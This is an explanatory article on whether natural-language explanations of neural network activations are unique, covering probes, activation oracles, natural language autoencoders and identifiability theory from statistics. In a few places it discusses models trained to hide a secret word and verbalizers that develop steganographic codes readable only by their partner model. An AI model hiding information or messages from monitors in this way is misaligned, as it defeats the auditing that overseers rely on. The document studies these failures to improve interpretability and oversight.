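# Identifiability limits on natural-language explanations of neural network activations

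## Methods that turn activations into text, and what a unique answer would mean

Between reading a prompt and producing the next word, a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which encode what the model has worked out about the text so far. People cannot understand these numbers by reading them. Since about 2020, researchers have built tools that translate activations into words, and the newest write several paragraphs of fluent English. Developers use these tools to look for beliefs or plans that do not show up in a model's answers, so it is important to know whether an activation has one correct translation or whether many different texts would pass the same test equally well.

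### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Given the sentence "She sat on the river bank", a transformer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. Real lists have thousands of entries, but in this invented example they have three, and "bank" starts as (1, 0, 2), the same list it would get in a sentence about loans. The first layer then adds to this list twice. Its attention step uses information from earlier tokens, here "river", to add (0, 1, 0). A small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately, adds (0.5, 0, −1). The list for "bank" is now (1.5, 1, 1), and the next layer adds to that.

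This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting list and $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. An activation, in the sense that matters for text explanations, is the list at one layer and one token position.

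Individual entries in the list have no fixed meaning because the residual stream has no preferred axes. A concept such as "financial institution" may lie along a direction that mixes many entries. The list is also a total, so we cannot tell from (1.5, 1, 1) alone which part came from "river", although someone with access to the whole model can record each addition as it happens.

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, which outputs a label rather than text. It is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property, such as whether a review is positive. If the probe works on new examples, the property is decodable from the activation. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may still make no use of the information, and that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. They recommend also training the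 same probe on random labels and measuring how much more accurate it is on the real ones. A probe detects only the property its builder chose in advance, and avoiding this limit is much of the appeal of methods that produce text.

### Where the words come from

The logit lens describes an activation using tokens from the model's own vocabulary. At the last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every possible next token. The lens computes $W_U h_\ell$ for the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$, as though the model ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reaches first place at the end.

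The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, and they may not. The tuned lens, a variant, fits a correction for each layer so that the result best matches the model's final output. The Jacobian lens uses the average effect of small changes in an activation on later outputs. Even these simple methods can therefore produce three different word lists from one activation, because they make different assumptions about how activations relate to words.

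Labels for parts of a network come from a second language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) traces the practice to work from 2023, in which a language model described what individual neurons respond to. Many neurons turn out to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a single label misleading. Researchers therefore moved to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary: $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

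$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

a cost for copying the activation badly plus a cost for using many directions at once.

The directions, usually called features, are initially unlabelled. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label. A model then scores the label by using it to predict whether other sentences will activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports labelling 540 features this way for about $50, of which $45 was spent on scoring. One label for a feature of Google's Gemma-2-2b, listed in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), is "references to specific tech products and their features". The score measures only how well a label predicts activation, so it gives no reason to choose between two labels that predict equally well.

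Another family of methods feeds the activation itself into a language model, which writes about it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) divides these methods into those that use no extra training, those that train the model on examples with known answers, and those that train it by reconstructing the activation.

Patchscopes needs no extra training. It gives a model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one under study as the model processes the prompt. Because the prompt repeats each item, the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the inserted activation represents. However, ordinary training doesn't include activations inserted this way, so the output can distort or lose information that the activation contained.

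Supervised training addresses that weakness. A method called LatentQA fine-tunes a model on activations paired with questions and answers, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training data to produce a general question-answerer. The prompt to an activation oracle contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the program adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to match its length:

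$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The training set held about a million examples with known answers: questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives), yes/no classifications, and predictions of the words just before or after the activation. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with hidden information, including twenty that had each learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle must have used information beyond the prompt's text.

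In more ordinary cases it is hard to tell, because an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this confound among the reasons oracles are difficult to evaluate. Supervised training also requires researchers to know the right answers in advance, and for most of what an activation might contain they do not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) at the AI company Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA pairs a verbalizer, which writes a text from an activation, with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Both are trained to make the reconstructed activation close to the original.

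### What it means for an answer to be unique

Suppose someone picks two whole numbers from 1 to 9 and reports only that they add up to 10. Nine ordered pairs fit, and hearing the sum again does not shorten the list, but an extra assumption can. If the listener assumes that the numbers are different primes, they must be 3 and 7, in either order. If the listener assumes instead that the numbers are equal, both must be 5. Each assumption gives a unique pair, ignoring order, and both pairs fit the report perfectly, so the listener has no reason based on the sum to prefer one assumption to the other.

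Statisticians call the property at stake identifiability. In the definition that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use, a model is a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of its parameters. The model is identifiable when two different settings never produce the same distribution of data:

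$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

They illustrate a failure of identifiability with a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings. Assuming that $\sigma$ is 1 makes the model identifiable, because the tosses then determine $\mu$. A better estimation algorithm would not help, because the problem lies in the model and its assumptions.

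Requiring a single setting is often stricter than necessary. *Identifiable Generative Models for Missing Not at Random Data Imputation* (2021) gives a looser definition, which starts with a relation $\theta_1 \sim \theta_2$ that specifies which settings count as equivalent. The model is identifiable up to that relation if two settings produce the same data exactly when they are equivalent. A set of settings that are all equivalent to one another is an equivalence class. In the primes example, "3 then 7" and "7 then 3" form one class. In the coin example, each value of the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ defines a class.

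Some classes are harmless. If a program sorts patients into hidden groups 1 and 2, exchanging the two names changes nothing about the patients. *Blessing of Dependence* (2022), a paper on statistical models with hidden variables, calls this sort of ambiguity "inevitable but trivial". A similar exchange in a text explanation can mislead a reader, because English words, unlike the group names, have meanings outside the program. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) considers a consistent relabelling, in which the verbalizer swaps which texts stand for which activations and the reconstructor undoes the swap. If the texts about trademarks and copyright are swapped in this way, the reconstructed activations and the score stay the same, but a person reading the text forms a false belief.

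Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the statistical term "identifiability" to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed standard of validity. They count two explanations as incompatible when both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different accounts of it. This qualification matters for text because different descriptions, such as "a passage about Korean history" and "a passage about the arrest of court officials", can both be right. The reasonable requirement is uniqueness up to paraphrase and level of detail, meaning that the texts that pass a method's test should make claims that can all be true together. Depending on the method, the test may be a label's predictive score, a correct answer to a question, or a close reconstruction.

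### What an explanation could be true of

Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a hint that the answer is C, and the model answers C. An explanation of one of the model's activations might include the claim that the prompt hints at C. If correct, this is a transcript-level truth, because a reader can verify it from the input text alone. The explanation might also include the claim that the model chose C because of the hint. If correct, this is a processing-level truth, which is a fact about what the model computes, plans or believes. A reader can't verify it just by reading the prompt.

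Denamganaï defines a claim as settled by an activation if it holds in every run of the model that could have produced exactly that list of numbers. The activation at one token need not preserve every detail of the prompt, so a verbalizer can write "the prompt hints at C" and be right about the prompt even though the activation it read had lost the hint.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using the example of a verbalizer asked which country a person called Alice comes from. The verbalizer might read the country from the target model's activations, or it might recover only the name "Alice" and supply the country from its own knowledge. When both models have learned the same fact, both routes give the same answer, so one cannot tell from a correct answer which route produced it.

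Only claims about the input text can be checked directly, by comparing them with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore measure confabulation (fluent but false claims) only in statements about the input. Checking what an activation encodes requires another tool, such as a probe, which has its own assumptions. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it is absent, because the information may be in a form the probe cannot detect.

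Claims about the model's processing are even harder to check. Denamganaï tests a claim about the hint by running the model again without it and seeing what the model chooses. This works because an experimenter can delete a hint from a prompt, which isn't possible with a belief such as "this conversation is a test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the model's true belief is unobservable. They can instead make prompts look more or less like tests and see whether the explanations shift in the expected direction. Such shifts are real evidence, but they are trends over many transcripts and don't confirm any single claim about a belief.

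The accuracy of a verbalizer's checkable claims shows how far to trust its uncheckable ones only if it produces both in the same way. A verbalizer that reconstructs the prompt accurately but describes the model's motives without evidence would do well on every check against the prompt and still be unreliable about the model.

### Unique, true and useful

Showing that an explanation is unique, true or useful does not establish the other two. The listener who assumed the numbers were equal had a unique answer, but it was wrong if the numbers were 3 and 7. Similarly, a verbalizer that always writes the same text for a given activation is repeatable, but a second training run might produce an equally repeatable verbalizer that writes something incompatible. An explanation can also be true only because it is vague. Denamganaï gives the example "the model is processing text", which is true of every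 activation. A more specific explanation can be true and still add little if it only restates a prompt that the investigator already has.

An explanation can be useful even when a fair amount of it is false. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA explanations for one such conversation repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language. NLA explanations regularly contain invented details, but here the team only needed them to suggest where to look, and could then confirm the problem in the training data.

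Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations of neural networks must be unique. One could ask only that they predict what a network will do or help people change it, and require uniqueness when the aim is understanding. For text explanations, the need for uniqueness seems to depend largely on how readers use them. An auditor who follows up by searching the training data loses some time if the explanation was one of several equally good candidates. The problem is more serious if the auditor reports that a model believed it was being tested, with the explanation as the only evidence, and another text with the same score would have left that belief out.

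## How a natural language autoencoder is trained, and where assumptions enter

The developers of an NLA have no known correct explanations to train on, so they need another standard for a good one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the method, counts an explanation as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Many different texts could meet that standard about equally well. Which one the NLA writes depends on other parts of the training setup, several of which its developers chose for convenience.

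### From activation to text and back

Training uses three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target model, stays fixed and supplies the activations, while the other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

The verbalizer's prompt contains instructions to describe a vector, with a special token marking the vector's place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply the activation by a fixed constant and substitute the result for that token's embedding, the list of numbers the model initially looks up for the token. The verbalizer then writes its text one token at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it computes. A second run on the same activation will usually give a different text, so even a fully trained NLA assigns each activation a probability for every possible text rather than a single text.

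The reconstructor receives only the text. It keeps the model's layers up to $\ell$, the layer the original activation came from. It reads the explanation inside a short prompt that asks for a summary of it. The activation at the prompt's last token then passes through an affine map, which multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the map is meant to convert the state of a model that has just read a description of a passage into the different state of a model partway through the passage itself.

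### The reconstruction score

Write $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the text and $AR(z)$ for the reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\right],$$

where the averages run over activations from a corpus of text and over the texts $z$ that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for each one. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

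$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}.$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. This number is calculated from the distance between vectors, regardless of whether the text is true.

Denamganaï points out that the loss is also limited because it compares each reconstruction with a single target. Training does not reward a description for ruling out a false account that closely resembles the true one. A description can therefore score well even if a reader cannot tell from it which account is true.

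### The warm start

Plain copies of the target model make a poor starting point because a language model has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so they begin with supervised training on texts written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5.

To make these texts, they cut passages off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. They then give Claude the same cut-off passage and prompt it to list the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next. They instruct Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the passage ends, and to describe the ending itself in the last feature. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

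In one example, a passage about a purge of Korean officials in 1519 breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude writes that the phrase requires the rest of the dynasty's name, describes the chronicle's formal style, and predicts that an account of a cabinet meeting will include quoted dialogue. These are sensible guesses about how a model might process the passage, but Claude made them from the passage alone, without seeing the activation. The supervised stage thus trains the verbalizer to predict such guesses from activations.

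Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "leads the witness" by design, because they wanted the verbalizer to begin close to its eventual task. They accept that this introduces unknown biases. To partly offset them, they used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, reasoning that Claude has less to speculate about when a passage contains no AI assistant. They add that they did not study the question carefully.

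The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. But the warm start can account for much more of the final score. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an unmodified run on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B reached an FVE of 0.61 after the warm start and 0.70 at the end. In the same work, replacing Claude's texts with mostly false ones reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

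Claude's format, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, also persists through the rest of training. The headings are harmless, but the warm start may fix the kinds of claim an NLA makes too. For example, a statement that the model "expects" a dynasty's name sounds like a report of the model's processing. But NLAs learned to write such statements from examples Claude wrote when prompted for them, so the phrasing alone is not evidence that the verbalizer detected an expectation.

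### Training for reconstruction

After the warm start, the two models train together. At each step, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation in a batch. An ordinary regression step then slightly changes the reconstructor's weights to move its output for each text closer to the original activation.

The verbalizer affects the error only through the texts it writes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. For the open models they use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each text relative to the others written for the same activation. If four texts lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.25, so the update makes the first two texts more probable and the last two less probable.

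Training updates both models at every step, so each adapts to the other. This is one way a relabelling can arise. If the verbalizer regularly writes "fourteenth century" for passages about the sixteenth, the reconstructor can learn to correct for the mistake, which then doesn't increase the reconstruction error.

The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

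The choice of reward function can change the texts without changing the FVE. The reward is the negative logarithm of the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the logarithm because Gemma-3-27B has a few extremely long activation vectors. They later began rescaling all activations to the same length, which removed the original reason for the logarithm. In informal experiments without it, training was slower, but the texts scored substantially higher for writing quality and coherence at the same FVE.

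### Chalnev's independent design

Slava Chalnev independently developed a method similar to the NLA, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. It has the same round trip and also uses GRPO, on the open model Qwen3-8B. Unlike the NLA, it adds the activation to the verbalizer's own activation at layer 1, as in an activation oracle. The reconstructor takes a weighted average over all the tokens of the text instead of using only the last one, and the score is the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction.

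The most important difference is that the warm start involves no imagined thoughts. Chalnev uses about 50,000 examples, a mix of questions with known answers and tasks that require predicting tokens near the activation. The resulting texts usually get the topic and structure of a passage right but the details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one text has Sarah giving away marbles.

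Such errors can occur even when the reconstructions identify their originals very well. Chalnev took 1,000 activations, generated a text for each and reconstructed an activation from each text. The nearest of the 1,000 originals was the right one in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev treats this as a check that the round trip works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good. On this account, the training signal rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a state like the original.

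Chalnev also guesses that training reinforces whichever approach the verbalizer starts with. If the verbalizer begins by describing activations, the reconstructor learns to work from descriptions, and further training reinforces them. The same happens if it begins by guessing the original passage. Chalnev had not tested this, but it follows naturally from the way the two models adapt to each other.

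### Choices that favour some texts over others

The training recipe contains a direct preference for the warm start, the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add the cost

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(AV_\phi \,\|\, AV_{\phi_{\text{init}}}),$$

where $AV_\phi$ is the current verbalizer, $AV_{\phi_{\text{init}}}$ is the reference and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They describe the reference as the verbalizer's "initialization", which could in principle mean the plain copy of the target model. In their description of the method, however, an initialized verbalizer is one that has been through the warm start, and Šekrst and Geld read the penalty the same way. The replication by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, likewise measures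 the divergence from the run's starting checkpoint, with $\beta$ at 0.01.

A standard result in reinforcement learning shows what this does. If the reconstructor stayed fixed, the best verbalizer under the penalty would be

$$AV^*(z \mid h) \propto AV_{\phi_{\text{init}}}(z \mid h)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(h,z)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r(h,z)$ is the reward for text $z$. Take two texts with equal rewards, and suppose the warm-started verbalizer was nine times likelier to write one than the other. The ideal verbalizer is still nine times likelier to write it. Where reconstruction cannot separate two texts, the penalty settles the matter in favour of whatever Claude's examples made more probable. A small $\beta$ weakens this preference, since even a slight advantage in reconstruction can then outweigh the starting odds.

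Chalnev instead measures divergence from the original Qwen model, which receives only the text and not the activation. This penalty favours ordinary English but is the same for two equally ordinary sentences about different subjects.

Both halves of the NLA start with the target model's weights, which is another assumption built into the method. A reconstructor with these weights processes text much as the target does. As Chalnev notes, the NLA can therefore score well easily by writing something close to the original passage.

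A verbalizer with the same weights also has the target's knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on data that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the study, even though the documents were not in the NLA's own training data. The researchers acknowledge that the verbalizer had implicit knowledge of the documents because it started from the modified model's weights. The name could therefore have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights.

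A length limit forces the verbalizer to leave things out. Anthropic's explanations run to just under 500 tokens, while Bazzani and Mossing allow 150. Training favours the details that most reduce reconstruction error within that limit, which may not be the ones an auditor needs. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem, or revealed the period in which a book was written. Performance on both tests improved early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction had displaced the relevant information.

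Much of an explanation's length appears to add little to its score. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes runs with a small penalty for each token. One penalty setting shortened explanations by 28% with almost no change in FVE, and a stronger one shortened them by about 40% but lowered FVE by 0.015. Some of the reduction may come from terser wording, so we can't tell from these figures how many claims were dropped.

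The choice of layer determines what information the verbalizer receives. Most of Anthropic's NLAs read a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model. Bazzani and Mossing trained theirs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested it on models that conceal a secret word. For six of these models, the verbalizer revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer, although it had never been trained on one. An explanation may therefore omit a fact because the activation came from the wrong layer.

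Rescaling removes an activation's length before the activation enters the verbalizer. The lists (1.5, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) point in the same direction, and both become roughly (0.73, 0.49, 0.49) at length 1. If the target model used length to represent something, such as the strength of a signal, the NLA's explanation could not reflect it. The rescaled activation is then multiplied by a constant, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest setting near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer. They found the verbalizer "meaningfully sensitive" to this constant but did not adjust it again during reinforcement learning.

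Finally, the loss is an average over a corpus, so distinctions that are rare in the corpus have little effect on the loss. About 95% of the training text for Anthropic's Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. For the open models, half the activations used in reinforcement learning came from chats. kitft's model card for the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on that training mixture, but the score could differ on other material.

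Chalnev found that the training corpus affects what the verbalizer's descriptions convey. After training on English text alone, the descriptions identified a passage's language no better than chance (50.7%), although a linear probe on the same activations reached 99.5%. Adding multilingual text raised the descriptions' accuracy to 78.5%. The activations already encoded the language, but the first verbalizer had not learned to report it.

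### Hidden codes, copying and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Šekrst and Geld build their criticism on this point. They argue that a good reconstruction shows that the text contained enough information to pick out the activation, and that a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly.

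Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated two ways training could fail. In one, which they call steganography, the verbalizer writes text that only the reconstructor can interpret. This happened in some early runs without the warm start, where the explanations became garbled while the FVE rose. They have not seen it since introducing the warm start, but they think enough further training would probably produce it.

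In tests of finished NLAs, paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against a code made of false statements, because a false detail such as "fourteenth century" survives paraphrase and translation.

The other expected failure is copying. If a verbalizer reproduced the input word for word, the reconstructor would have nearly everything it needed, but an auditor would learn nothing new. Anthropic's NLAs can't copy a whole input, because they were trained on contexts longer than the maximum explanation length, but they sometimes quote sentences from it.

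Bazzani and Mossing found more copying when an NLA received activations from twelve consecutive positions. Its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the passage. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the twelve-position NLA, so a short quotation could in principle achieve most of the score. However, the extra quoting did not seem to hurt results much on their auditing tests.

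False claims are already common in working NLAs, and their origin is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning directly encourages them, because the rate of verifiably false claims stayed roughly flat over training. They had some reason to expect the rate to fall, since deleting true claims from an explanation damages the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The rate may not stay flat in general, because claims became less accurate during reinforcement learning in the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B run in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.

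The warm start is a plausible source of the verbalizer's invented details. Claude reads the whole passage and quotes details from it, while the verbalizer must produce the same text from one activation that may not contain those details, so supervised training rewards good guesses. The leading prompt cannot be the only cause, because Chalnev's verbalizer also invents details and never trained on imagined thoughts. It was, however, trained to predict nearby tokens, which is another form of guessing.

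Even a correct claim may come from the verbalizer rather than the activation, as in the earlier example of the country Alice comes from. Chalnev adds that the verbalizer might reason as well as recall. Given an activation from partway through a calculation, it might recover the problem and solve it while writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list such inferences among the method's limitations, along with the inability to trace a claim to a particular part of the activation.

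## Proofs about recovering hidden variables

Hidden (or latent) variables are unmeasured quantities that a model uses to explain data. Statisticians who study them, like the developers of an NLA, often have no known answers to check against. A psychologist might explain test scores by abilities that no test measures directly, and several sets of abilities may explain the scores equally well. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have been proving which assumptions narrow the choice. Most of their proofs concern numerical hidden variables, so applying them to text takes further argument.

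### Rotating Gaussian variables

Suppose, in an invented example, that two school tests depend on a verbal ability $v$ and a numerical ability $n$:

$$\text{test}_1 = 3v + n, \qquad \text{test}_2 = v + 3n.$$

Across students, each ability follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The two abilities are independent, so a student's verbal ability $v$ gives no information about their numerical ability $n$. A researcher sees only the scores and wants to recover $v$ and $n$.

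On a graph of one ability against the other, the students form a round cloud of points. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables,

$$a = \frac{v+n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{n-v}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each of them mixes both originals. One could call $a$ general ability and $b$ a leaning towards numbers over words. Because the cloud is round, it looks the same from the new axes, so $a$ and $b$ also follow bell curves with variance 1 and are also independent. In terms of the new variables, the scores are

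$$\text{test}_1 = 2.83a - 1.41b, \qquad \text{test}_2 = 2.83a + 1.41b.$$

Under both descriptions, each test has a variance of 10, and the covariance between the tests (a measure of how much their scores rise and fall together) is 6. The means, variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, so the scores cannot show whether students have two separate abilities or a general ability and a leaning, however many students take the tests.

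Any other angle would work just as well. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the failure by counting equations and unknowns. Two tests give the researcher three numbers, two variances and a covariance, but the mixture has four unknown coefficients. The shortfall grows with more variables, because $n$ variables give about $n^2/2$ such numbers for $n^2$ unknowns.

### Independent component analysis

The rotation cannot be detected only because the cloud is round. Suppose instead that each ability is equally likely to take any value between −1.73 and 1.73, which again gives a variance of 1. The cloud is then a square, which looks like a diamond from the turned axes. $a$ reaches its maximum of 2.45 only when both abilities equal 1.73, and then $b$ must be 0. When $a$ is 0, $b$ can be anything from −2.45 to 2.45. Since $a$ gives information about $b$, a researcher who requires independent variables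 can reject this pair.

Independent component analysis (ICA) is built on this idea. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture $x = As$, where the hidden variables in $s$ are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. The basic version also assumes no noise and as many observed variables as hidden ones. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than its parts are, so ICA searches for the combinations of the observed variables that are least Gaussian. Under these assumptions, those combinations are the hidden variables.

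The proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues shows which step fails for Gaussian variables. If variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of terms that each involve one variable, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. A rotation $A$ can therefore turn one independent set into another only if $A^\top D A$ is diagonal, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of the original log densities. For Gaussian variables with variance 1, these derivatives are the same constant everywhere, so every rotation satisfies the condition. For other distributions they vary, so at some point the entries of $D$ all differ, and only reorderings and changes of sign satisfy the condition there.

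ICA cannot recover the order, sign or scale of the hidden variables. For example, doubling a variable and halving its coefficients leaves the data unchanged. These ambiguities rarely matter, and neuroscientists have widely used ICA to separate sources of brain activity.

### Why independence fails for nonlinear mixtures

A neural network can mix its inputs in far more complicated ways than by adding them up, so the natural extension of ICA assumes $x = f(s)$, where $f$ can be any smooth, invertible function. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that recovering $s$ from $x$ always has infinitely many solutions unless one restricts $f$.

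In the early 1950s, the statistician George Darmois found a simple way to build false solutions. For example, a researcher might want to explain people's observed heights and weights with two independent variables.

1. Keep height as the first variable.
2. For each person, find the share of people of the same height who weigh less. In symbols, this is $z = P(\text{weight} < w \mid \text{height} = h)$, a percentile within the height group.
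3. Within every height group, percentiles run evenly from 0 to 1. Height therefore gives no information about $z$, so the two variables are independent.
4. Height and percentile together determine weight, so the new pair contains all the original information.

The result is an independent pair, height and "weight for one's height". The researcher could equally have started with weight and obtained weight and "height for one's weight", or started with any smooth combination of the two measurements. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case" in which any observed variable could count as one of the hidden ones, judging by independence alone.

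Knowing the true distributions of the hidden variables doesn't help either, because transforming each variable separately can give it any distribution while keeping the variables independent. Non-Gaussian distributions, which made recovery possible in the linear case, therefore don't rule out any alternatives here.

Another counterexample comes from Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2021), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*. Two hidden variables are spread evenly over a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Inside a disc of radius $c$, rotate each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance $r$ from it:

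$$\text{angle} = a\,(r - c).$$

Points outside the disc don't move. Each ring of points inside it turns as a whole, so the points remain evenly spread and the new coordinates are still independent. Ghosh and colleagues use $a = 3.6$ and $c = 0.9$ in their illustration. Points halfway out, at a distance of 0.45, turn by about 93 degrees, so the two variables nearly swap, with one sign reversed. Points near the edge of the disc hardly move.

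The example refuted a 2021 preprint's theorem that hidden variables are recoverable if each can take its full range of values whatever the others are. The revised preprint added another assumption, but Ghosh and colleagues found it unclear what that assumption meant for the process that generates the data, or whether anyone could test it.

### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that neural networks cannot learn "disentangled" representations from unlabeled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. In a disentangled representation, changing one real factor behind an image, such as an object's position, changes one number. By the late 2010s, many machine-learning researchers hoped that neural networks could discover these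 factors without labels.

Their proof extends the 45-degree rotation to other distributions. Suppose that images show a square whose position and size are independent, each taking values from 0 to 1 with equal probability. One image has position 0.84 and size 0.5. Converting each number to the value at the same percentile of a bell curve gives 1 and 0. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and −0.71, and converting back to percentiles gives 0.76 and 0.24.

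Applied to every image, these steps produce two new variables that are again independent and evenly spread. But changing the position alone now changes both of them. In general, the construction is

$$f(u) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(u)))\big),$$

where $g$ makes each variable uniform, $h$ makes each uniform variable Gaussian, and $A$ is a rotation (or a reflection) with no zero entries. There are infinitely many such matrices, and each gives a different $f$ that leaves the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one.

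Two programs could draw the images. One starts from position and size, while the other starts from the new pair, converts it back to position and size, and then draws. Both produce the same distribution of images. A network that separates position and size has disentangled the variables of one program and entangled those of the other, and no number of images can show which program was used. People may find position and size more natural, but that preference cannot come from the distribution of the images.

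The theorem covers arbitrary data sets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem does not account for structure in real-world data, which could lead some methods to recover the true factors in practice. The original paper includes a large experiment that tested whether they do.

### Twelve thousand models and their random seeds

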